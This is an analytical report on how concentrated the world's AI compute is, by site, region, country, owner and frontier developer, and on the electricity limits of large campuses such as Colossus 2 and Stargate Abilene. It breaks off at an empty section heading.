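The power of the five largest sites and the total for all 99 set limits on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but calculating it exactly would require the size of every site.

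The five largest sites have 7.9%, 6.6%, 5.2%, 4.3% and 4.1% of the tracked power. Squaring these shares and adding them gives about 169 points. The other 94 sites have 11,281 MW between them, or 71.9% of the total. They add the fewest points if they are all the same size, 120 MW each:

94 × 0.764² = 55 points

That makes the lowest possible index 224. The other sites add the most points if their power is in as few places as possible. None can be larger than Fairwater Atlanta, the fifth-largest site, which has 636 MW. At most, then, 17 sites have 636 MW each, one has the remaining 469 MW and the other 76 have practically nothing:

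17 × 4.05² + 2.99² = 288 points

The highest possible index is therefore 457. Dividing 10,000 by each of the two limits gives the equivalent number of equally sized sites, which is between 22 and 45.

The index's upper limit can be lowered using the earlier November version of the page, in which the fifth-largest site was DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, with 473 MW. Prometheus has since moved above it. Growth at Prometheus and Colossus 2 accounts for about 0.5 GW of the 0.6 GW added to the database's total between the two versions, which leaves too little for another new site that large. If no site outside the top five has more than 473 MW, the index can't exceed about 384, equivalent to 26 equal sites.

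The index for the whole world is much lower. If the tracked sites hold 46% of the world's power, each one's share of the world total is 0.46 times its share of the database total. The index squares each share, so the tracked sites contribute 0.46² times their own index, or 47 to 81 points. The untracked sites would add almost nothing if they were very small, and 16 points if they all had 100 MW, which would mean about 184 sites with 0.29% of the world's power each.

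The world index is then between about 47 and 97, the same concentration as roughly 100 to 210 equally sized sites. Even an unknown 1 GW campus would add only about 9 points. The coverage estimate matters more, because the calculation squares it. If coverage is between 30% and 79%, the index could range from 20 to 250.

### How the shares have changed since 2024

Estimating past shares requires a world total for each date. The totals in the first three rows of this table count chips as operating one quarter after their sale. For example, Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales add up to 5.0 million H100e by the end of September 2024, so the table uses that as the operating total at the end of December. The last row uses the total calculated from the database's coverage.

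| Date | World (million H100e) | Largest site (million H100e) | Largest site's share | Five largest (million H100e) | Top-five share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 2.0% | 0.36 | 7.2% |
| December 31, 2025 | 16.5 | 0.47 | 2.8% | 1.65 | 10.0% |
| March 31, 2026 | 20.2 | 0.69 | 3.4% | 2.03 | 10.1% |
| November 30, 2026 | 36 | 1.48 | 4.1% | 4.85 | 13.5% |

The list of the five largest sites changed almost completely during 2025. At the end of 2024, it consisted of Colossus 1, three Google sites in Nebraska and Ohio, and a STACK Infrastructure data center. The fifth-largest had only 54,000 H100e. A year later, New Carlisle was the largest, followed by Fairwater Atlanta, the two Colossus sites and Stargate Abilene, which was fifth with about 254,000 H100e.

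The top-five share appears flat between December 2025 and March 2026 partly because of the cutoff date. Colossus 2's second group of processors was running by April 6. Counting it six days earlier, on March 31, would have raised the share from 10.1% to 11.5%.

The five largest sites' share of the world's AI compute rose by about three percentage points between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, whether the world total counts operating chips or all chips sold. Their share of operating chips rose from 7.2% to 10.0%. Companies had sold 6.9 million H100e by the end of 2024, and the five sites' share of all compute sold rose from 5.2% then to 8.2% a year later. Using sold chips for 2024 and operating chips for 2025 would give a rise from 5.2% to 10.0%, which would wrongly suggest that the share had nearly doubled.

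The length of the lag also matters. The table below extrapolates from the end-2025 totals, assuming 2.6-fold growth a year, so that the same method covers all three dates.

| Top-five share | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | November 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-quarter lag | 7.2% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| Two-quarter lag | 10.0% | 13.0% | 16.0% |

With either lag, the share grows by 60 to 70% in just under two years. This is better evidence of a rise than the 13.5% in the previous table, which comes from a different method. However, the lag may have changed. If it shortened from two quarters in 2024 to one in 2026, as CoreWeave's faster installation might suggest, the share rose only from 10.0% to 12.2%, which is small compared with the errors in the chip estimates.

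Missing sites could also make the rise look larger than it was. The database is least complete for 2024 because it omits most sites that were already open by then. If two unknown sites had 100,000 H100e each at the end of that year, the top-five share was 8.9% rather than 7.2%. The largest sites' share has probably grown since 2024, but the measured increase is too small to be sure.

### Why the database's own share is misleading

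When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it wrote that the 13 sites in it had about 15% of the compute delivered worldwide. The sites in the database now have about 46% of deployed compute. The share rose mostly because the researchers found more sites, so these figures don't show that concentration tripled in a year. The database had grown to 75 sites by August 4, 2026, 86 by mid-September and 99 by the end of November.

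The two percentages also have different denominators. The first is a share of the roughly 15 million H100e that companies had delivered, including chips that weren't running yet, while the second is a share of deployed compute. In between, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 26% of the world's compute on March 31, 2026, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e.

Calculations that use only the tracked sites can make concentration appear to fall when it is rising. The five largest sites' share of tracked compute fell from about 39% in March 2026 to 29% in November because the researchers had added dozens of smaller sites to the database. Their share of the world's AI compute rose over the same period.

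The same problem affects the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. With 13 sites, the index can't be lower than 769, its value if all 13 are equal. It is now at most about 384. Adding sites to the list was enough to cause this fall, so it doesn't show that compute became less concentrated. Measuring a trend would require estimates for the same sites at each date, or an index for the whole world.

### How growth rates determine the share

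A site's share rises if the site grows faster than the world's compute, and falls if it grows more slowly. If T_site is the number of months the largest site takes to double, and T_world is the number of months the world takes, then after t months:

share = starting share × 2^(t/T_site − t/T_world)

A site's share of the world's AI compute is its compute divided by the world's, and both grow exponentially. If both double every seven months, the share stays the same. If the site's compute doubles every seven months and the world's every ten, the share doubles 1/7 − 1/10, or about 0.043, times a month, which is once every 23 months or so.

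Compute at the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The growth rate of the world's total is less settled. Epoch AI first estimated from chip sales since 2022 that it was also 3.3-fold a year, which would keep the largest site's share constant. But sales grew unusually fast in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI now finds that quarterly additions of compute grew about sixfold that year and have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months.

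That newer figure is for the compute added each quarter, while the share depends on all the compute in operation. After a surge like the one in 2023, the total can grow faster than the additions for a while, because each year's new chips are numerous compared with the small stock that existed before. The total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year measured. This is what different rates for the world would do to the largest site's share if the site itself kept growing 3.3-fold a year:

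| World growth per year | World doubling time | Yearly change in the site's share | Time for the share to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 7 months | None | Never |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | +10% | 7 years |
| 2.6-fold | 8.7 months | +27% | 3 years |
| 2.3-fold | 10 months | +43% | 23 months |

The largest site's share doubled in about 22 months, from 2.0% at the end of 2024 to 4.1% in November 2026. At the latest measured rate, 2.6-fold, the share would take about three years to double.

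The difference is mainly due to the choice of dates. The world's compute grows fairly smoothly as thousands of racks start up, while the size of the largest site stays flat for months and then jumps. At the end of 2024, Colossus 1 had not grown since September and would double in size in February. The last date came soon after a large increase at Colossus 2, so the comparison starts at a low point and ends at a high one, which exaggerates the trend.

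Measuring from the end of September 2024, just after Colossus 1 opened, gives a longer doubling time. About 3.6 million H100e were operating worldwide then, and Colossus 1 had 2.8% of them. The largest site's share took 26 months to rise from there to 4.1%, a pace that would double it in just under four years. The trend estimate of three years is between the two results, so the rule and the measured shares agree about as well as they could with so few jumps.

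Under the same rule, a site that stops growing has an infinite T_site, so its share halves each time the world's compute doubles. Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and has added none since. Its share fell from 1.7% to 0.8% in 11 months.

The growth rates of the world's AI compute and of the largest site's compute are both too uncertain to rule out a falling share. If the world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the largest site's share would fall by 12% a year at the low end of Epoch AI's range for that site's growth (2.3-fold) and nearly double each year at the high end (5.1-fold).

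## How does the picture change by region, country, owner and developer?

AI compute looks only slightly more concentrated by metropolitan area than by site, but far more concentrated by country and by owner. In November 2026, the largest site had about 4% of the world's operating AI compute, and the largest known group of neighboring sites had about 5%. By contrast, five companies owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, and three quarters of it was in the United States, according to an incomplete dataset from earlier that year. Some developers also depend heavily on a few places. At the end of 2025, one campus in Indiana had about 40% of the compute that Anthropic used, and two sites in Memphis had about 90% of SpaceXAI's.

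### Adding up neighboring sites

Epoch AI counts data center buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and, usually, are less than 10 km apart. This rule splits several large groups of AI data centers into separate sites. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them at both Stargate Abilene and Stargate Shackelford, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* puts the two 20 km apart, so they count separately. Microsoft's new campus is next door to Stargate Abilene but counts separately because it has a different owner. In Memphis, Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 separately even though SpaceXAI owns both.

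In the business park in New Albany, Ohio, Meta's Prometheus and a Google campus are across Beech Road from each other, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, and Google has four campuses in the three counties around Columbus. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany*, *Google Columbus* and *Google Lancaster* estimate 324,000, 332,000 and 130,000 H100e for three Google sites there, a total of 786,000 H100e, which is slightly more than Prometheus has.

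This table adds up the operating compute in each area and compares it with the largest single site.

| Area or site | Sites included | Compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | Colossus 1 and 2 | 1,751,000 | 1,586 |
| Central Ohio | Prometheus and three Google sites | 1,556,000 | 1,449 |
| Colossus 2 alone | One | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Abilene | Stargate Abilene (the other two have not opened) | 1,019,000 | 824 |

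Central Ohio leads Colossus 2 only if the gas plants at Prometheus started on time. With Prometheus at its August size, the area had 1,322,000 H100e, less than Colossus 2. But the total leaves out Amazon's and Microsoft's data centers in New Albany. Cleanview, which tracks data center construction, lists Amazon's Beech Road campus among the largest under construction in Ohio, but it doesn't distinguish AI data centers from others, so the campus may add little AI compute.

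Grouping sites by region modestly raises the largest shares of world compute. If the world has about 36 million H100e in operation, Memphis has 4.9% and central Ohio 4.3%, compared with 4.1% for Colossus 2 alone. Memphis, central Ohio, Abilene, New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta together have 5.9 million H100e, or about 16%, while the five largest sites have 13.5%. The share held by the five largest regions could be higher than 16%, because a region with many medium-sized sites might have more compute than New Carlisle or Atlanta.

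No single unit suits all such rankings. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that a 2010 ranking compared single buildings by floor area, the best measure available then, and that by 2015 the focus had moved to campuses of several buildings. Assessing the risk of a regional power failure would require totals for whole areas. For a training run that needs one owner's chips to work together, the relevant totals are those for each owner, with Meta's chips counted separately from Google's.

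The Abilene area is due to grow the most. Epoch AI projects that Shackelford will have 1,400 MW and 3.6 million H100e once its tenth building opens in November 2028, and that Microsoft's campus will have 672 MW and 1.5 million H100e a year earlier. Together with Stargate Abilene, they would have 2.9 GW and 6.1 million H100e, six times the area's current compute. Compute would grow more than power because Epoch AI expects both new sites to use NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

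Even so, Abilene's share of the world total might not rise. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 240 million H100e by November 2028. The three sites would then have 2.5% of it, slightly less than the 2.8% that Stargate Abilene has today. The sites could also open late. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Shackelford's first building would open in January 2027, but a month later it had moved the date to August 2027. Construction is due to end in February, according to a state filing, and Epoch AI now allows another six months to install and test the equipment.

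### How the Abilene expansion passed to Microsoft

Microsoft's campus began as an extension of OpenAI's. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, started clearing land for two more buildings in early November 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, wrote that the company had considered expanding further in Abilene "but ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He didn't explain in that statement why OpenAI preferred them. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had more than half a dozen other US sites under development, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin.

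NVIDIA and Meta reportedly showed interest in the land before Microsoft took it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. The deal, which Crusoe announced on March 27, covers the two buildings and a 900 MW power plant on the site. By comparison, the gas plant next to the OpenAI buildings is 350 MW, and Oracle has described it as a backup. Crusoe (2026) expects to power up the first building in mid-2027, while Epoch AI estimates September.

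The change of customer will make compute look less concentrated by site, even though Crusoe will still have ten buildings on one tract of land, with 2.1 GW of capacity. If Oracle had owned the chips in all ten, they would have counted as a single site under Epoch AI's rule, with about 1,500 MW of IT power. They will instead count as two sites, with 824 MW and 672 MW, and will contribute about half as much to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. OpenAI's own compute will be more spread out, however, because the company is building elsewhere instead.

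### States

Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 15 sites in Texas, more than in any other US state. It lists seven each in Ohio and Virginia and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. These five states have 37 of the 99 sites in the database.

However, the number of sites is a poor measure of compute. Texas's 15 sites include two that aren't running yet, Shackelford and Microsoft's Abilene campus. Tennessee isn't among the five states, but its two Colossus sites have more compute than the four sites in central Ohio.

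### The United States and China

The most widely available estimate of countries' shares is from early 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the US had about 75% of the total performance in its dataset and China 15%, while Britain, Germany and Japan, which had been important in older kinds of supercomputing, had only marginal shares. The dataset covered 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, though its compilers thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* now marks the dataset as deprecated and refers readers to the newer database of sites.

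The newer database can't simply replace that estimate, because its coverage favors the US. Epoch AI started with 13 sites, all American, and began adding other countries later. Its researchers depend on announcements, press reports and permits, so they are more likely to miss a company that announces little in a country that publishes few permits. The US share of tracked sites is therefore probably higher than its share of the world's compute.

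Still, the known Chinese sites are far smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI reported that the campus had 7% as much compute as Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its compute figure for Colossus 2, which lowers the ratio to about 5.5%.

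Horinger is closer to Colossus 2 in power than in computing capacity. It has about 14% as much IT power, but only about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180. Huawei's Ascend chips do less computation per watt than NVIDIA's newest ones, and Epoch AI also assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty, based on a reported occupancy rate for the area. Epoch AI judges that three buildings at Horinger are running, partly from the colored streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images. It projects that the site will have 141,000 H100e by early 2028, only about a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

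Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger than Horinger. According to Epoch AI's data from June 2026, it has had about 130,000 H100e since January, twice as much as in late 2025.

A third Chinese site may be larger than both. In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter (凤凰网科技, 2026, *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心*). Z.ai's shares rose 37% amid the reports (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*).

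The same report suggests that Z.ai was using little of that capacity. It described several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, at one or more locations. A current NVIDIA chip needs about 2 kW, including its share of other equipment, so 10,000 of them would use about 20 MW. Unless the clusters were many times larger than the stated minimum, they would use only a small part of a gigawatt. Even if Z.ai filled 1 GW of IT power at Horinger's ratio of compute to power, it would have about 480,000 H100e, a third of what Colossus 2 has.

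Figures for Inner Mongolia allow a very rough estimate of China's total AI compute. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, wrote in May that the region had about as much AI compute as Colossus 1 and roughly 17% of the national total. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 276,000 H100e, so China would have about 1.6 million H100e, or about 7% of what was operating worldwide at the time. China's total would be slightly more than Colossus 2 has now.

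The estimates of China's share, 15% and then 7% a year later, don't show that it halved, because they come from different methods and both are weak. Chinese statistics may miss privately owned chips, and it isn't clear that they measure computing speed in the same way as Epoch AI. Neither figure covers chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. Inner Mongolia plans to expand a great deal. Trivium China reports that the projects already running there account for only 7.5% of the planned investment.

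### Malaysia and the Gulf

DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is one of the largest known sites outside the US. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that it would have about 490,000 H100e by October, up from 34,000 at the end of 2024. The October figure is more than twice what Horinger and Zhangbei have together. DayOne has a second site nearby, in Kempas.

Epoch AI's June data didn't include the owner or user of the chips at Nusajaya, so we couldn't tell from a large Malaysian share of AI compute who benefits from it. In the United Arab Emirates, the parties are known, but little compute was running. The Emirati company G42 is to own the chips at Stargate UAE, and OpenAI is to use them. According to the June data, the first 250,000 H100e were due to open on December 1, 2026, and the site was due to reach a total of 2 million by January 2028. It would then be larger than Colossus 2 is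 today, but would have only about 2% of the world's compute if the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These shares count all chips bought, whether or not they were running. On the same basis, the five largest sites had 8.2% at the end of 2025, so the five largest owners had almost nine times as much compute as the five largest sites.

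The Herfindahl-Hirschman index shows a similar gap. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), or about 25% of the roughly 20 million sold by then. The other four companies had 46% between them. The index is lowest if they had equal shares:

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154 points

The other owners would add a little more. That puts the owners' index at the lower end of the range that US competition authorities call moderately concentrated, equivalent to fewer than nine owners of equal size. The world index for sites was about 47 to 97 in November 2026, equivalent to at least 100 sites of equal size. The 11 months between the two dates can't explain a gap of more than tenfold.

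Ownership can be much more concentrated than location because the largest owners have many sites. Google is the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100e operating at the end of 2025. Losing its largest tracked site at the time, in New Albany, would have removed about 210,000 H100e, or 6% of Google's compute. A decision by Google's management, however, could affect a fifth or more of the world's operating total.

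The rise from 63% to 71% is also probably real but imprecise. Epoch AI's ownership data leaves out some chip makers and owners, and it starts in 2024 because Epoch's earlier figures for Google's chips were too incomplete to compare. It also doesn't cover 2026, when SpaceXAI, which isn't one of the five, added about 1.2 million H100e at Colossus 2.

### How much each developer depends on one site

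Chip ownership doesn't show how much compute each frontier developer uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and Google and Meta use only part of theirs to develop and run frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five frontier developers were together using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 37% of the world's operating compute, assuming chips start working one quarter after they are sold. OpenAI used the most, with just over 10% of the world total.

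Dividing a developer's largest site by its total measures how much the developer depended on one place. The last column gives the results using the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for each total.

| Developer | Total (H100e) | Largest site | Site (H100e) | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 45% | 40–50% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle | 471,000 | 40% | 27–56% |
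| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta Temple | 170,000 | 17% | 10–28% |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Stargate Abilene | 255,000 | 15% | 12–20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google New Albany | 210,000 | 13% | 8–21% |

SpaceXAI depended on a single area much more than the 45% in the table would imply. Colossus 1 had another 276,000 H100e, which brought the two Memphis sites to 554,000, about 90% of the company's total. The table's figures for the other developers assume that each had all the compute at its listed site, which is more doubtful for some than for others.

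For Anthropic's share, the attribution of New Carlisle is fairly secure, because Amazon is widely reported to have built the campus for Anthropic. Anthropic's total compute is less certain. Epoch AI based its estimate mainly on a competitor's claim, OpenAI's statement to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, which suggests a lower total. If its compute were also 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, and New Carlisle would have been nearly two thirds of that. But this estimate could be too low, because Anthropic may pay less for each unit of compute, since it uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips, and much of its growth may have come late in the year.

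Amazon also has a site in Madison County, Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was probably the only user. If it was, these two Amazon campuses had about 56% of Anthropic's compute.

OpenAI may have had more compute at a Microsoft site, Fairwater Atlanta, than at Abilene. Fairwater Atlanta had about 370,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users without saying how they divide it. If OpenAI used all of it, the site had 21% of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's total for OpenAI also excludes the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. That compute could be up to a quarter as large as the total, and adding that much would lower Abilene's share to about 12%.

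The estimates for Meta and Google are the least certain, because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between frontier AI and the systems that choose ads and other content. Epoch AI calls Google DeepMind's use of the New Albany site speculative. Meta's percentage also depends on the date. Prometheus had 87,000 H100e in October 2025 and 419,000 by January 18, 2026. If the buildings added between those dates were already running on December 31 and Meta used them all for its frontier lab, its largest site had 42% of the lab's compute rather than 17%.

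### How this changed in 2026

Anthropic spread to many more sites during 2026. It had relied mainly on Amazon and Google, but it added SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave as suppliers. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using Colossus 1, which it rents from SpaceXAI, by the start of June. Anthropic also began using part of Colossus 2, which it shares with SpaceXAI and the AI coding company Cursor. Epoch AI's June data also list Anthropic at Amazon's site in Ridgeland, Mississippi, which has 170,000 H100e, and at Lake Mariner, where the cloud company Fluidstack serves both Anthropic and G42.

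New Carlisle grew too, from 471,000 to 818,000 H100e, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic now depends on it less. Epoch AI hasn't published a total for Anthropic in late 2026, but a rough one can be built from the sites:

| Part of Anthropic's compute | H100e, if expansions opened on time | H100e, if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 276,000 |
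| Madison County | 510,000 | 210,000 |
| Ridgeland | 170,000 | 170,000 |
| Lake Mariner | 270,000 | 110,000 |
| Everything else it used at the end of 2025 | 490,000 | 490,000 |
| Total | 2,534,000 | 2,074,000 |
| New Carlisle's share | 32% | 39% |

In the second column of figures, New Carlisle's share is almost the same as it was at the end of 2025. Both totals are probably too low, though, because they exclude Colossus 2 and any additional chips Anthropic may have rented from Google or CoreWeave. For example, if Anthropic has a third of Colossus 2, New Carlisle's share falls to between 27% and 32%. Anthropic has therefore probably become less dependent on its largest site, but how much less depends on contracts whose details aren't public.

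The same deal had the opposite effect on SpaceXAI. By renting out Colossus 1, it gave up the use of one of the two sites that had nearly all its compute. Most of what it still uses for its own models is probably at Colossus 2, and it doesn't have all of that site to itself. Its dependence on one site is partly a business decision, since it could end a rental and take the chips back if the contract allows. It would still depend on Memphis, because that is where it built its data centers.

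Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's largest known site, has grown about as fast as the company's total compute. Abilene quadrupled from 255,000 to 1,019,000 H100e in 11 months, and OpenAI's total quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. If the total kept growing at that pace, OpenAI had about 6.2 million H100e at the end of November 2026, and Abilene had 16% of it, almost the same share as a year earlier. If the total only tripled in a year, in line with OpenAI's planned spending, Abilene's share was about 21%.

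## Why do companies build so much in one place, and what limits it?

Companies build large campuses mainly because that is the quickest and simplest way to get many chips working together. It probably isn't much cheaper per chip. The main limit on a campus is how much electricity the company can get at one location, and how soon. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI avoided waiting for the grid by burning gas in its own turbines, but by late 2026 it needed grid power to keep expanding.

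### What a company gains from one campus

The chips in a training run keep exchanging results, so a delay in one part of the system holds up the rest, as the think tank IFP explained in 2024. Distance adds delay because a signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through fiber. A message therefore crosses a campus hundreds of times faster than it travels between distant cities. Long links also add points of failure and make it harder to schedule work and save backup copies of a partly trained model.

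Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* adds that using a single campus makes it easier for a company to change its training methods. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but a method that needs heavy communication may work only on one campus. This advantage is hard to value. Recent methods rely more on data that models generate, which is easier to spread across separate sites, but a new technique could reverse that trend.

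Building on one campus is also simpler, because a company deals with one set of local officials and needs skilled workers and materials in only one area. It can also expand next to what it already has. In late October 2026, for example, Musk announced that two more buildings at Colossus 2 would be running, one by the end of November and the other in December (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

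Data center companies have often looked for old industrial sites because they come with power equipment. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes how the industry spent two decades reusing the electrical infrastructure that closed American factories left behind. But few factories ever used a gigawatt, and even the largest aluminum smelters use only 1 to 2 GW, so few old connections are big enough for a new campus.

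### Is a large campus cheaper?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion, and buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, labor and land account for the other $14 billion. IT power is about 1.14 times server power, so a gigawatt of IT power costs about $39 billion, including $26 billion for hardware.

Putting chips in one place does little to reduce the hardware cost, because any discount depends on how many chips the company buys in total. Most savings would have to come from the other $12 billion or so. If one large campus cut those non-hardware costs by 10% compared with several small ones, the total would fall by only about 3%.

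There is little direct evidence on whether even that saving exists. Epoch AI put the cost of Stargate Abilene at $32 billion, or about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power. It probably calculated that figure from typical costs, in which case the figure can't show whether large sites are cheaper than small ones. Splitting a campus would also add little to the cost. Epoch AI found that fiber links between 23 sites would add less than 1% to construction costs.

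### What speed is worth

Finishing sooner matters more than small savings on construction. Cleanview estimates that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). For a gigawatt campus, that is $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so a year's delay would lose the owner about as much revenue as it cost to build everything except the hardware. The 10% saving on construction would be worth only about six weeks of revenue.

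One contract suggests that the estimate may be low. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two Memphis sites, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 and a third of Colossus 2, it is paying about $20 million a year per megawatt of IT power. That figure is revenue rather than profit, but an owner that has already bought its chips loses money while they have no electricity.

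The fastest companies now build a gigawatt campus in under two years. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power about 16 months after SpaceXAI began clearing land there, partly because the company started with an existing warehouse. Stargate Abilene, which was built from bare ground, took about 29 months.

A company that builds on one campus has to solve problems such as finding land and getting permits only once. Small data centers can open faster, and a company could build many at once, but it would have to solve those problems for each site. The campus keeps this advantage only while its location can supply enough power.

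### How much power one place can get

In the US, utilities take more than 55 months to process a request to connect 200 MW or more, according to Epoch AI. That is almost twice as long as Abilene took to reach a gigawatt and more than three times as long as Colossus 2 took. Smaller requests generally go through faster, so companies have some reason to spread their compute across smaller sites.

Grid connection queues are long partly because many other projects are in them. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* that more than 2,500 GW of projects are stalled worldwide. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centers, so it doesn't measure demand for AI. The IEA thinks better grid equipment and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term.

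A grid connection is useful only if nearby power plants have electricity to spare. Epoch AI searched for US gas plants with unused capacity and found that the most at any one plant, about 800 MW, was at Rock Springs in Maryland. That plant runs only when local demand peaks, and over a year it produces 2% of what it could. Its spare capacity would support 570 to 670 MW of IT power, about the size of Fairwater Atlanta, the world's fifth-largest campus. Epoch AI also found 23 plants in the eastern US, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, that could together supply over 10 GW. Their owners may not be willing to sell that power, but the search shows that power is much easier to find across many sites than at one.

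Transmission lines set a higher limit. Even the highest-capacity corridors in the US, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. No campus operating today uses a third of that, but SpaceX plans a 6 GW site in Cochise County, Arizona, which would need nearly all of one such corridor. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that SpaceX has offered to pay $3.6 billion for grid upgrades there. That is only $0.6 billion per gigawatt, so the time it takes to build the lines is probably a bigger obstacle than their cost.

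New power plants also take years to build. Meta's finished buildings at Hyperion cannot open until two gas plants are ready, which is expected at the end of 2028. By Cleanview's revenue estimate, the 1,117 MW of data center capacity due to open then could have earned $11 billion to $13 billion for each year of delay. This delay is stronger evidence of a power shortage than OpenAI's decision not to expand at Abilene, because Microsoft took over that expansion along with a new 900 MW power plant.

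Companies can get more power from an existing grid by agreeing to use less at busy times. Epoch AI cites an estimate that US grids could supply another 76 GW to data centers that cut their use for about 22 hours a year. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that serves Memphis, asked xAI for a similar arrangement at Colossus 1. xAI promised to install batteries and to be able to reduce its demand at 30 minutes' notice, according to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image showed 720 large Tesla battery units at the company's Memphis hub by July 2026.

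### How Colossus 2 outgrew the grid

Utilities told xAI that grid power for Colossus 1, its first data center in Memphis, would take years. The company brought in mobile gas generators instead, and the data center was running four months after they arrived. For Colossus 2, xAI bought the site of an old power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, filled it with turbines, many of them on trailers, and ran power lines across the state line to the data center.

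Cleanview's counts for 2025 and May 2026, and the figures Gaffney gives for July, show how fast the plant grew.

| Date | Turbines | Generating capacity | IT power at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 27 | 495 MW | 239 MW |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | About 1,300 MW | 490 MW |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | 946 MW |

The plant always had far more capacity than the computers needed. Cooling used some of the extra capacity, and SpaceXAI was also installing turbines ahead of its next group of chips. A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines in case some break down.

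The Memphis utility was supplying less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and 2 together in August 2026, according to a newspaper report that Voltgrid News cites. The two sites had almost 1,300 MW of IT power at the time. Cleanview instead puts Colossus 1's grid power at 300 MW, because satellite images show a second substation there. Even with 300 MW, the grid could have supplied less than a quarter of what the two sites' computers could draw.

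This was faster than experts expected. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, and thought that much would require a large gas pipeline. Seven months later, Southaven had turbines that could produce 1.3 GW with enough fuel, but only a small gas line. The chips running in May needed only about half of the 1.3 GW, so the gas supply could still limit the plant at full load.

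Turbines are also hard to get. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, after ordering another $925 million worth the previous quarter for delivery through 2029. Together those purchases cost about 6% as much as a campus the size of Colossus 2, so price alone wouldn't stop a rival from doing the same. Limited supply might, since SpaceX accounts for two thirds of the order book of Solaris, its main turbine rental partner. Installation also takes time. At Stargate Abilene, Crusoe needed 13 months to build 360 MW of gas generation, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*.

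### What the permits allow

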